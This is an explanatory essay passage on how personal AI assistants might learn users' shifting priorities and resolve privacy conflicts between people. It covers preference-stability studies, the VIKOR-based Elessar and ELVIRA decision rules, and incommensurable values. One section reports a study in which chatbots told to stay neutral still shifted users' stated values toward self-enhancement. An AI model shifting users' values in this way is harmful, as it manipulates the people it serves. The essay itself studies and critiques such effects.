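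Careless clicking doesn't explain this. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. On the hard pairs, they also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each of the patients' features. The difference between the two patients' weighted totals best predicted inconsistency, with people wavering most when the totals were nearly equal.

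A logistic choice model predicts this pattern even if a person's weights never change. Someone will pick the higher-scoring patient 86 per cent of the time if the gap in scores, multiplied by the consistency parameter β, is about 1.8, and almost always if the gap is large. So the inconsistent answers are a reason to ask more than once, but they don't show that anyone's priorities changed.

The researchers also looked for changes in the priorities themselves. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With a simple linear method, two models of the same person agreed on 82.7 per cent of pairs on average. For simulated participants who followed one fixed rule throughout, the figure was only 89.3 per cent, so more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could come from fitting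 each model to a few dozen answers.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. The patients now differed on up to eight features. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, again mostly on the hard ones. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person also agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Fitting errors alone would not produce that trend, since they should be just as large after one day as after ten. The trend is therefore some evidence of real change, though the correlation is weak (−0.12).

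People with unstable preferences are harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues grouped people by how stable their answers and fitted models were. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict a person who answers the same question both ways. But in the unstable group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training, so the models were going out of date within days.

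Over the sessions, the most stable group came to rely on fewer features of the patients, a change that is harder to judge. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case an assistant should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

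Both studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients, over at most two weeks. Frank has more practice at deciding who can see his photos, which might make his choices more consistent, but he also decides faster and in more varied moods.

### What a short chat can do

An assistant can also shift the priorities it is trying to measure. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 200 adults in the United States. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote advice, and filled in a 19-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. One dilemma was about whether to take a better-paid job in another city when the person's partner preferred to stay.

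The groups' procedures differed only in the second round, before participants wrote their advice. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to act as thinking partners, without recommending anything or arguing for any value. A fourth group of 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and could not reply to it.

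The main measure compared personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) with social values (conservation and self-transcendence), on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6. After the chat, the balance moved towards personal values in all three groups by more than it did among those who had only read the summary:

| | Extra shift after the chat | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
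| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

These effects are small to medium, about as large as those in experiments designed to change people's values. The change was mainly in self-enhancement values, which cover power and achievement. Participants did not report caring much less about other people. How much participants liked or trusted the model did not predict how much their values changed.

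The shift had largely disappeared by the end of the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI. By then, the differences from the comparison group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

The cause of the shift is less clear. People who chatted spent a median of about four minutes longer on the second round than those who read the summary, so the extra time to think may have mattered as much as anything the models wrote. The dilemmas were also about strangers, and Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether people would shift further when discussing their own lives. Some effects of this kind last longer than this one did. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot that was trying to change people's moral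 judgements had effects that lasted two weeks.

The result about timing is the most useful one for someone building an assistant. Suppose Gimli helps Frank write a post about his medal and then asks how much recognition matters to him. Frank may rate it higher than he would have that morning, and Gimli would store that rating as a lasting fact about him. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's priorities before the conversation or separately from it, or checking them again later.

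### When to update the model

Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow legitimate changes in a user's priorities, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore changes that come from tiredness or lapses of attention. They describe giving more weight to recent choices to handle legitimate changes, and making learning less sensitive to inconsistent answers to handle noise. A designer has to know which problem the user has before choosing between these remedies.

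A simple updating rule shows why. Suppose Gimli gives privacy a weight of 0.3 and, after each choice, moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the weight that choice suggests. One tired evening, Frank posts as if the weight were 0.1. If the fraction is one-tenth, the estimate falls only to 0.28, but if it is one-half, the estimate falls to 0.20 and Gimli starts exposing him. Now suppose Frank really changes instead, and every choice from then on suggests 0.6. After five choices, the estimate has reached only 0.42 with a fraction of one-tenth, but 0.59 with one-half, so no single fraction handles both cases well.

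Gimli can interpret a change better by looking at when it appears. If Frank gives different answers to the same close question within one sitting, Gimli should keep his weights unchanged and lower its estimate of his consistency. If he cares more about attention every Friday night and less every Saturday morning, the change depends on context, and Gimli can store it under late nights. If he has chosen more privacy for several weeks in many different settings, his general profile is probably out of date.

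Frank's reasons help too. If he says that a stranger turned up at his hotel after his last post, he has learned something about the effects of posting, and Gimli should change the effect score for security before changing any weights. If he says that he has grown tired of everyone knowing his business, his priorities have changed.

Serramia and colleagues suggest detecting changes by predicting a user's preferences again from time to time and comparing the result with the existing rule. This takes no effort from the user, but the new prediction can differ because other people have changed their answers. Harold's assistant might relax his privacy settings because users who used to resemble him have relaxed theirs. When a prediction changes, the assistant should therefore ask Harold before changing his settings.

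Gimli still has to decide what to do about Frank's regrets. It could record that Frank wants attention at night and keep posting, or it could treat his morning judgement as the one that counts. Gimli can't tell from Frank's choices which is right, so it should ask him, preferably in the afternoon, whether he wants it to post at midnight when he tells it to. Until he answers, it has good reason to hold the posts until morning, because Frank can still publish a delayed post the next day but can't take back his location once 500 people have seen it.

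## Choosing an action when values conflict

Holding Frank's late-night posts until morning works because they mainly affect Frank, and he can decide the next day whether to post them. In Times Square, a post about Frank would also expose Harold, so Gimli needs a decision rule that weighs one person's values against another's.

Ajmeri and colleagues adapted Elessar's rule from VIKOR, a method that ranks options by how close they come to an ideal. They wanted a rule that gives the people involved a high total benefit while protecting whoever would do worst.

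### How VIKOR ranks options

VIKOR was designed for engineering projects, where every design does well on some criteria and badly on others. Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, illustrate it with a beginner who has to choose one of three mountains and cares equally about low risk and high altitude:

| | Risk (1 to 5) | Altitude | Total loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
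| Low mountain | 1 | 3,000 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle mountain | 2 | 3,750 m | **0.375** | **0.25** |
| High mountain | 5 | 4,500 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ideal would be a mountain of 4,500 metres with a risk of 1, which doesn't exist. VIKOR measures how far each real mountain falls short of it on each criterion:

loss = weight × (best score − this option's score) / (best score − worst score).

The best and worst scores on each criterion come from the available options, and if all options score the same, the loss on that criterion is zero. Here both weights are 0.5. The middle mountain is a quarter of the way from best to worst on risk and halfway on altitude, so it loses 0.125 on risk and 0.25 on altitude. Its total loss, S, is 0.375, and its largest single loss, R, is 0.25. The other two mountains each lose the full 0.5 on one criterion, so the middle one has the lowest S and the lowest R.

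Often one option has the lowest S and another the lowest R. VIKOR then combines the two measures, and the option with the lowest Q wins:

Q = k × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − k) × (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R).

The number k, from 0 to 1, is the weight on total loss. If k is 1, only the total counts, and if k is 0, only the largest loss counts.

Including R lets VIKOR choose compromises that a weighted sum can't. If three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on privacy and pleasure, no set of weights gives the third the highest weighted sum. With equal weights, each extreme option has a total loss of 0.5 and a largest loss of 0.5, while the compromise has a total loss of 0.6 and a largest loss of 0.3. Q is 1 − k for the extremes and k for the compromise, so the compromise wins whenever k is below 0.5.

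Opricovic and Tzeng restate altitude in kilometres above the foothills and number the risk scale from 6 to 10. VIKOR still picks the middle mountain after these changes. TOPSIS, a rival method that also counts an option's distance from the worst possible one, uses a different way of removing units in its original version, and with that version its choice switches from the low mountain to the middle one.

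### Frank and Harold in Times Square

Ajmeri and colleagues apply VIKOR to eight criteria, which are Frank's four values and Harold's four. Frank gives pleasure and recognition a weight of 2 each, Harold gives privacy a weight of 4, and all the other weights are 1. Four of the eight criteria have the same score whatever Gimli does, so they cause no loss. The losses on the other four follow from the paper's scores, and the last three columns are the paper's own results for k = 0.5:

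| Share with | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | **4.5** | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | **2** | **0.17** |

Sharing with everyone has the lowest total loss, but Harold loses 4 on privacy. If Gimli tells only Grace, no single loss is larger than 2, and the total loss is only a third of the way from the lowest to the highest. This option's Q is 0.5 × ⅓ + 0.5 × 0 = 0.17. Gimli therefore tells only Grace.

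Ajmeri and colleagues report this example only for k = 0.5, but calculating from their table shows that a different k can change the decision. For any k, sharing with everyone has a Q of 1 − k, and telling only Grace has a Q of k/3. The two are equal at k = 0.75, and above that Gimli posts publicly. Opricovic and Tzeng describe a k above 0.5 as deciding by majority rule, near 0.5 as deciding by consensus, and below 0.5 as deciding with a veto.

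A public post would break Harold's explicit prohibition, but the decision rule doesn't stop Gimli from making one. Norms affect the calculation only through the effect scores, which are supposed to reflect how well an action complies with the norms and what sanctions might follow. A developer who sets k to 0.8 has therefore overruled Harold, probably without realising it. Frank shouldn't set k alone either, because he gets the post he wants if k is high.

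The result also depends on the weight Harold gives privacy. With k at 0.5, telling only Grace wins if his weight is above 3. Between 2 and 3 it ties with a public post, and below 2 the public post wins. If Harold raises his weight from 4 to 5, telling only Grace becomes the best option on both measures, so it wins whatever the value of k. Harold might raise his weight because he cares more about privacy, or because he has realised that a higher weight gets him the outcome he wants. The rule treats both cases the same, and the example sets no limit on anyone's total weight. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones and suggest that sanctions, or something like guilt, might help.

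Harold's privacy score for telling common friends matters even more. The table sets it at 0, the same as for telling the whole world, although far fewer people would learn where he is. Suppose it were 0.75, halfway to the 1.5 he gets when only Grace knows. His loss would then be 2, and telling common friends would have a total loss of 4 and a largest loss of 2. That total would be the lowest of the three options, and the largest loss would tie for lowest, so the option that came last would win for every k above 0.

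### When an option disappears

VIKOR scores each option relative to the others, so removing an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Opricovic and Tzeng acknowledge this and think it reasonable if the ranking is a competition among the available options. How well Gimli protects Harold's privacy therefore depends on what other options are available to it.

Suppose Gimli no longer offers its last-ranked option, sharing with common friends. Frank's security now ranges only from 0 to 0.5, so a public post counts as ideal for his security and its total loss falls to 4. Telling only Grace still has a total loss of 5. The largest single loss is still 4 for the public post and 2 for telling only Grace. The public post now has the better total but the worse largest loss, and both options get a Q of 0.50. Removing an option that Gimli would not have chosen has turned a clear decision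 into a tie.

Opricovic and Tzeng point out that a decision-maker can avoid this effect by fixing the best and worst score for each criterion in advance, but that isn't enough here. With the original scales for each value, the public post keeps its total loss of 4.5, but the options still tie because the formula for Q also rescales S and R to the range of the available options. When two options are left, one with the lower total loss and the other with the lower largest loss, their scores are always 1 − k and k. The sizes of the differences don't matter, so a gap of 0.01 in total loss counts as much as Harold's entire loss of privacy.

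A designer would therefore have to fix the scales for S and R too. For example, S could run from 0 to 13, the sum of all the weights, and R from 0 to 4, the largest weight. Telling only Grace would then score 0.44 and the public post 0.67, whether or not Gimli also offered the option of sharing with common friends.

### Whose loss counts as the largest

Ajmeri and colleagues call R the worst-case individual regret, and say that minimising it makes the decision fair. They connect it to the philosopher John Rawls's *maximin* principle, which favours the option whose worst-off person does best. But R is the largest loss for any one person on any one value, and doesn't add up a person's losses across different values.

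Adding them up changes who does worst. The scores in this table come from multiplying each of the paper's original scores by its weight and adding the results for each person:

| Share with | Frank's total loss | Harold's total loss | Frank's weighted score | Harold's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

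If Gimli tells only Grace, Frank loses 5, which is more than Harold loses under any option. If R measured the largest loss to one person, R would be 4 for a public post and 5 for telling only Grace. The public post also has the lowest total loss, so with this R it would rank first for every k above 0.

R doesn't reflect Frank's loss because the loss is spread over three values. Pleasure and recognition have identical scores in this example, so a designer could merge them into one value, enjoyment, with a weight of 4, without changing anything about Frank, Harold or the post. But telling only Grace would then cause a single loss of 4, the same as the other options, and the tie would be broken by the total, which favours a public post. This rule therefore protects a person more when the designer records what that person cares about as one value instead of several.

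Rawls's principle concerns how well off people end up, not how far they fall short of their best option. The last two columns give the scores for this measure. On this measure too, the worst-off person does better with a public post (Harold, at 1.5) than if Gimli tells only Grace (Frank, at 0.5). But telling only Grace has the highest combined score, 8 compared with 6.5 for a public post. Elessar's choice is therefore best for the two people's combined score but not for the worst-off person, which is almost the opposite of how the paper explains it.

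These figures don't mean Gimli should expose Harold, who has explicitly refused and whose one large loss may well be more serious than several small disappointments for Frank. But a designer who wants to prevent any single severe loss should say so, because that is a different aim from protecting the worst-off person. In the paper's simulations, which measured each user's experience as a whole, Elessar improved the worst individual result. The simulations support the paper's claim better than the Times Square example does, but they don't guarantee the same outcome in every decision.

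VIKOR's origins may explain the confusion. The climber is one person with two criteria, so the "individual" whose regret VIKOR limits is a criterion. Once the criteria belong to different people, a loss on one criterion is no longer the same as a loss to one person. A designer could fix this by adding up each person's losses before comparing people.

### When the best option is only slightly better

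The option with the lowest Q may lead by only a small margin, so the original method accepts it as the single solution only if it passes two tests. Its lead over the next option must be at least 1 / (J − 1), where J is the number of options, and it must be best on S, R or both. If the lead is too small, the method returns every option within that distance of the best.

With three options, the first test requires a lead of 0.5. Telling only Grace leads the public post by 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33, so it fails that test, but it passes the second because it is best on R. The original VIKOR would therefore return both telling only Grace and the public post as acceptable compromises. Opricovic and Tzeng (2007) kept the requirement to pass both tests when they restated the method.

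Elessar is more lenient and requires the option with the lowest Q to pass only one of two tests. It must either beat the next option by a threshold h or be best on both S and R. In Times Square, telling only Grace doesn't have the lowest total, so the decision depends on h, which the example doesn't specify. Gimli tells only Grace if h is 0.3, but if h is 0.4, both options are close enough to count as acceptable and Elessar lets Gimli choose either. Ajmeri and colleagues say that h reflects the user's attitude to risk, so Frank's attitude could determine whether Gimli exposes Harold.

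The original method can return a list because a human is supposed to make the final choice. Opricovic and Tzeng suggest using the list as a basis for negotiation. An assistant that acts alone has to decide how to use the list, and choosing at random makes poor use of the information that two options are close. Gimli could show Frank both options and explain that one would reveal where Harold is. If Frank doesn't answer, telling only Grace keeps his promise and leaves the other option open.

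### Photos of several people

On most social networks, the person who uploads a photo decides who sees it, and everyone else in it can only complain afterwards or remove their name. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) describes an agent that recommends an audience for a photo when the people in it disagree. Each person has their own agent, and the uploader's agent collects the scores.

In the paper's example, Kay wants to upload a photo that also shows Dan and Zoe. A sharing policy sets how many steps of friendship a viewer may be from the person and how close each friendship must be. Kay prefers up to three steps and a closeness of at least 6, Dan two steps and 6, and Zoe two steps and 8. ELVIRA considers each person's preferred audience, plus one audience that is nobody's first choice. It can also offer each audience a blurred or cropped version of the photo.

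For each audience, ELVIRA calculates a utility score for every person in the photo. A viewer counts for more if they are closer to that person and fewer steps away. If the photo is unedited, the person's score rises for each viewer they wanted to include who can see it, and falls for each one who can't. Each viewer they didn't want to include raises the score if the person is happy to share more widely, as Kay and Dan are, and lowers it if they would rather share less, as Zoe would.

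ELVIRA also calculates a value score, using the four broad directions on Schwartz's circle. Each has a specific meaning for photo sharing:

- An audience promotes *openness to change* if it was nobody's first choice, so that everyone compromises.
- The most private audience promotes *conservation*.
- Accepting somebody else's preferred audience promotes *self-transcendence*.
- An audience promotes *self-enhancement* if the person gets their own way or gains more utility.

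Each person ranks the four values, and ELVIRA uses the equal-step conversion to give them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. It adds the points for values that an audience promotes and subtracts the points for values that the audience demotes.

Kay ranks self-transcendence first, followed by openness to change, conservation and self-enhancement. Zoe's preferred audience gains 4 points for self-transcendence because it is someone else's choice, and 2 for conservation because it is the most private. It loses 3 for openness to change because it was somebody's first choice, and 1 for self-enhancement because Kay gets less utility from it than from her own choice. Kay's value score for this audience is therefore 2.

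### Multiplying utility by values

ELVIRA multiplies each person's utility score by their value score and adds up the products for everyone in the photo. Mosca and Such chose multiplication so that utility and values have equal influence whatever their ranges. Multiplication does have that advantage over addition, because if ELVIRA measured everyone's utility in units half as large, all the products would double and the ranking would stay the same.

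But multiplication produces strange results when scores are negative. Consider four audiences, with invented scores for one person:

| Audience | Utility | Value score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Co-workers | −3 | −4 | **12** |
| Classmates | −3 | 4 | −12 |
| Neighbours | −3 | 2 | −6 |

Letting co-workers see the photo would lower this person's utility and go against their values. The two negative scores multiply to 12, so this option gets the best score of the four. The 2021 formula doesn't prevent this. A later version of ELVIRA puts a minus sign in front of the product when both scores are negative, which turns the 12 into −12.

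The correction doesn't help with the last two rows. Sharing with classmates and sharing with neighbours have the same negative utility, and sharing with classmates is better for the person's values. It still gets the lower score, because multiplying a negative utility by a larger value score makes the result more negative. Similarly, when the value score is negative, an audience with higher utility gets a lower score.

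A value score of zero also causes trouble. Dan ranks conservation first, then self-enhancement, openness to change and self-transcendence. If Zoe's preferred audience gives him less utility than his own, his value score for Zoe's audience is 4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 0. His product is then zero however much utility he loses, so his preferences about who sees the photo don't affect that audience's score.

A designer could avoid these problems by putting utility and values on fixed scales and adding the two scores, so that raising either one always improves the option. The designer would then have to decide how much utility a point of value is worth. Multiplying the scores avoids that decision, but makes the exchange rate depend on the scores.

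Adding up the products also favours people who want large audiences. Utility is a sum over viewers, so someone who wants 500 people to see a photo will usually have more utility at stake than someone who wants five. ELVIRA applies the same formula to everyone, whoever uploaded the photo, but that doesn't give them equal influence.

### Critical questions and explanations

ELVIRA then checks the proposed audience against three *critical questions*, an idea from the argumentation research that also produced value-based reasoning. The questions are whether another audience would have a higher total score, whether another with the same score would promote people's values more, and whether anyone in the photo would reject the offer. ELVIRA recommends an audience only if all three answers are no.

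These questions can't catch a mistake in the scores. The first checks that the audience has the highest total, and the second breaks ties. The third doesn't give people a veto, because ELVIRA assumes that everyone accepts the audience with the highest total. Any audience that passes the first question therefore passes the third, including one that got its high score because two negatives cancelled out. Mosca and Such assumed cooperation deliberately, because they designed ELVIRA for the common case where the people in a photo mean each other no harm.

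The questions are more useful for generating explanations. In the example, ELVIRA recommends Zoe's preferred audience. It tells Kay, who wanted a wider one, that her choice could have negative consequences for the others, would not make them happy and would not preserve everyone's privacy. This is a *contrastive* explanation, which tells a person why they are not getting what they asked for. Zoe is getting the audience she wanted, so her explanation just lists the benefits of the recommendation.

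The explanation would help Kay understand which values the system considered, but not notice an error in the calculation, because it omits the scores and what she is giving up. She could object more easily if it listed the strongest point on each side.

Explanations can also reveal private information. ELVIRA tells Kay which audiences Dan and Zoe asked for, so she learns that Zoe wanted to keep the photo from people Kay would have included. *PACCART* (Di Scala and Yolum, 2023) aims to share only the necessary information about each person's preferences while still explaining why the system shared it. Gimli could do the same in Times Square by telling Frank that someone with him objects to a wider audience, but with only Harold there, Frank would know who it was.

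### The user, the total or the worst-off person

Elessar and ELVIRA both assume that an assistant should consider everyone its actions affect, but an assistant could instead do what its own user wants. Gimli works for Frank and has far more information about his priorities than about Harold's. If it served only Frank, it would not have to estimate other people's values or determine whether a weight of 4 means the same to Harold as to Frank. Frank would also remain responsible for what he shares, as he is when he posts without an assistant.

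The obvious problem is that Harold has no say. Woodgate (2025) argues in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent which puts only its own interests first may harm others, and that ethics essentially involves concern for someone else. An assistant that serves only its user can harm people faster and more often than the user could, since Gimli won't forget to post about Harold as Frank might.

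Minimising total loss counts Harold's losses in the same way as Frank's. It is attractive mainly because it doesn't impose a large loss on one person to spare another a small one. But it allows many small gains to outweigh one serious harm. If nine people in a photo each gain 1 from a public post and the tenth loses 8, posting produces the better total, even if the tenth person is hiding from a violent former partner. The designer could give that loss a much larger number, but that number would then serve as a moral rule.

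Protecting the worst-off person would prevent this. Rawls defended his principles by imagining people who choose rules for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried a version of this thought experiment in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their own position chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first more often than people who did know. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk did.

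This is good evidence that the idea appeals to people when they set their own interests aside, but it doesn't show whether Gimli should apply the principle to each post. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes Rawls as applying his principle about the least advantaged to the distribution of income and wealth and the design of organisations. The worst-off person in a society may be poor for life, while the worst-off person in a decision about one post may only be bored for an afternoon. Taken literally, maximin would also let a tiny loss to that person block a large gain for everyone else.

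It might make more sense to apply the principle over time. If Harold always gets his way when he and Frank disagree, Frank could end up much worse off over a year, even though each decision looked fair. Elessar's simulations measure fairness partly by comparing what users accumulate over a period. Gimli could do the same by recording who gave way last time. But it shouldn't treat Harold's privacy as something he owes Frank, even if Frank has given way many times.

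A system can also combine principles, as Elessar does with k. Woodgate reports that in a simulation of berry harvesting, agents that combined several ethical principles achieved more fairness and sustainability than agents that followed only one. However, different combinations suited different scenarios, so a designer still has to choose among them.

In the Times Square example, much of the case for protecting Harold doesn't depend on who loses more. Harold has not agreed to let the public know where he is, and Frank has other ways to enjoy himself. A simple rule would treat Harold's refusal as a limit and let Frank choose among the remaining options. By the paper's scores, Frank loses 2 by sharing with common friends and 5 by telling only Grace, so he would share with the friends. If the scores are right about how much Harold minds his acquaintances knowing where he is, his prohibition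 was too narrow, and Gimli should ask him whether it also covers friends.

Limits of this kind work well for two people but badly for thirty, because someone in almost any group photo will object to it. An assistant can sometimes avoid the choice by changing the options. ELVIRA does this by offering a version of the photo with someone blurred or cropped out. For location sharing, Gimli could tell Grace immediately and post about Times Square after Harold has gone home, as long as the post leaves him out.

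## Trade-offs that no fixed weight settles

Gimli can resolve some conflicts by delaying a post or blurring a face, but often no such option exists. A choice can also be hard even when it affects only Frank. Suppose he has to decide who can see his location for the summer. Option A shows it only to his close friends and scores 0.9 on privacy and 0.2 on pleasure. Option B shows it to his whole school and scores 0.3 on privacy and 0.8 on pleasure. Gimli asks which he prefers, and Frank says he can't decide.

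What Gimli should do next depends on why Frank can't give an exchange rate between privacy and pleasure. Frank may have one but not know it. He may refuse to trade one for the other at all. Or he may understand both options perfectly, be willing to trade, and still find that neither is better.

### Not knowing, refusing and finding neither better

If Frank doesn't know his exchange rate, Gimli can estimate it by asking him to compare more options. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that there is always a rate to find. Random error around a fixed rate could explain why people waver on repeated questions, as they did in the kidney studies. But people's choices also shift systematically with how the options are presented, which random error would not cause. This isn't conclusive, because a misleading presentation could also sway someone who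 has a fixed rate.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term *protected values* for values that people will not trade for others, and Philip Tetlock calls the forbidden exchanges *taboo trade-offs*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, revised 2025) gives an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month, and you are indignant. Raz thinks that believing companionship and money can't be exchanged is part of what makes a person capable of that kind of relationship. He doesn't think you are indignant because companionship is worth more than money, since anyone who took the money would then be acting against reason.

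A refusal is usually easy for an assistant to act on. If a company offers Frank money for his mother Grace's medical records, he knows he wants to say no. Gimli should store this as a limit, because any finite weight on her privacy would imply a price at which he would sell. It also shouldn't raise the offer to find his price, since that only works on people who are unsure of their exchange rate and will make someone who refuses to trade angrier. Limits stop helping when two protected values conflict, for example if Frank could get his mother urgent treatment only by revealing something she made him swear to keep secret.

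The remaining possibility is that A and B are *incommensurable options*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Some philosophers use the word differently. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) calls things incommensurable if no common unit measures them, and points out that we can often rank such things anyway. For example, nobody can say how many slices of apple pie a lifetime achievement is worth, but the achievement is clearly better. So the lack of a common unit for privacy and pleasure doesn't explain why Frank is stuck.

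### The small-improvement test

Chang illustrates the standard test for incommensurable options with a choice of dessert. You try a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. To find out whether they taste equally good, you add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it. If the two desserts had been equal, the improved pie would taste better than the sorbet, because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. But you may well find that neither the sorbet nor the pie with cream tastes better. In that case, the original pie was not better than the sorbet, worse than it, or equal to it.

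The argument predates the philosophical debate about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later helped develop the basis for swing weighting. Raz applied the argument to careers. If neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a clarinettist seems better, a slightly better job as a lawyer may still not be better than the career as a clarinettist.

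Gimli can run the test by offering Frank A+, a version of A in which his close friends can also leave comments. Privacy stays at 0.9 and pleasure rises from 0.2 to 0.25. Frank prefers A+ to A, but he still can't choose between A+ and B. If he had thought A and B equally good, he should have preferred A+ to B.

### Parity, vagueness or ignorance

Philosophers disagree about what passing this test shows. One view is that the options can't be compared. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues instead that they can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

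Chang's main argument starts from the question of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to be, and they don't seem exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone hopeless. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Working back up the series one step at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. In *Parity and Comparability* (2016), Andersson objects that this begs the question. Anyone who believes some options are incomparable will expect comparability to fail somewhere in the series, so they have no reason to accept her premise about small differences.

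John Broome and others think "better" is vague, as "bald" is. A man with a little hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and one more hair doesn't settle it. Chang accepts that the small-improvement test alone doesn't rule this out. According to a review of the 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, she replies that we can settle a vague case arbitrarily, such as by tossing a coin, but that doing this in a hard choice leaves something unresolved. I don't find this decisive. People can feel that something is missing after an easy choice too, since the option they chose rarely replaces everything about the one they gave up.

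Chang's dessert example is meant to rule out the simplest opposing view, that hard choices are hard only because we are ignorant. On that view, either one setting is better for Frank or they are exactly equal, and he can't tell which. But you are the authority on what tastes better to you right now, so there is no further fact for you to be ignorant of. If the cream might be too small an improvement to notice, she says, you can add more until you are sure the pie has improved.

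But adding more cream doesn't fully answer the objection, because similar things are easier to compare than different ones. You can tell that adding a book makes a suitcase heavier, yet be unable to tell whether the suitcase is heavier than an armchair, with or without the book. The suitcase and the armchair still have exact weights. Similarly, you could be sure that the cream improved the pie and still be a poor judge of pie against sorbet. Chang's argument therefore depends on there being no fact about your tastes beyond your own judgement. That is plausible for dessert but less so for a whole summer, when Frank may discover that he misjudged how much he would mind being visible.

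These theories imply different actions for Gimli. If Frank only lacks information, one setting may suit him better, and trying each for a week might show which. If the settings are on a par, or "better" is too vague to rank them, there is no answer to find, and more questions will annoy him without settling the choice.

### Why a weighted sum or a shortlist can't recognise a hard choice

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented at FAccT 2026, Wang (2025) argues that current AI agents can't tell when options are incommensurable. He calls this the *Identification Problem* and traces it to the two usual ways of pursuing several objectives at once.

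A weighted sum gives every option a number, so it can only rank one option above another or treat them as equal. If privacy and pleasure each have a weight of 0.5, A and B both score 0.55 and Gimli treats them as equal. A+ scores 0.575, so Gimli immediately picks it over B. The calculation can't represent Frank's hesitation between A+ and B.

The other way is to list the Pareto-optimal options without ranking them. A and B both belong on the list, because A is better for privacy and B for pleasure. They would both be on it whether Frank considered them exactly equal or strongly preferred one. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. No sane person finds this choice hard, but an algorithm that only removes dominated options has to keep both, because each provides something the other doesn't.

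Wang is right about both methods. He also rejects using an agent's own uncertainty as a sign that a choice is hard. An agent that gives each of two options a 50 per cent probability of being chosen may consider them equal, or may lack information.

Wang's wider claim, that nothing designed as an optimiser can recognise a hard choice, is too strong. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, had already suggested replacing the usual objective function with a partial order, which lets a system judge one outcome better than another, equal to it, or incommensurate with it. And Wang's own proposed solution consists of ordinary optimisers. His argument works best as a criticism of systems that have a single set of weights, or only a shortlist.

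Language models can easily write that a choice is hard, but Wang thinks they are playing the part of a decision-maker, not weighing objectives of their own. Frank needs Gimli to recognise accurately when he would agonise over a choice, even if Gimli doesn't agonise itself. Whether a system can learn to do that is a practical question.

### What follows if a system never finds a choice hard

Wang describes three problems for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. He considers the *blockage problem* the most important. Experts could agree completely on which values matter and also agree that no exact set of weights is correct. A system that needs exact weights can't represent what they agree on, so any plan that relies on supplying the correct weights is blocked.

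This shows that the system would misrepresent the experts, but not that it would act badly. If any weight on privacy from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable, an assistant that uses 0.6 will always make an acceptable choice. The harm comes from making the same choice every time. An app with millions of users and a weight of 0.4 on privacy would resolve every choice like Frank's in favour of exposure, and nobody would notice that there had been a choice. People can also make the decision earlier. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, showed which ones traded deaths against equal access across regions, and left policymakers to choose. Once someone has chosen a rule, the software can rank patients without having to identify hard cases.

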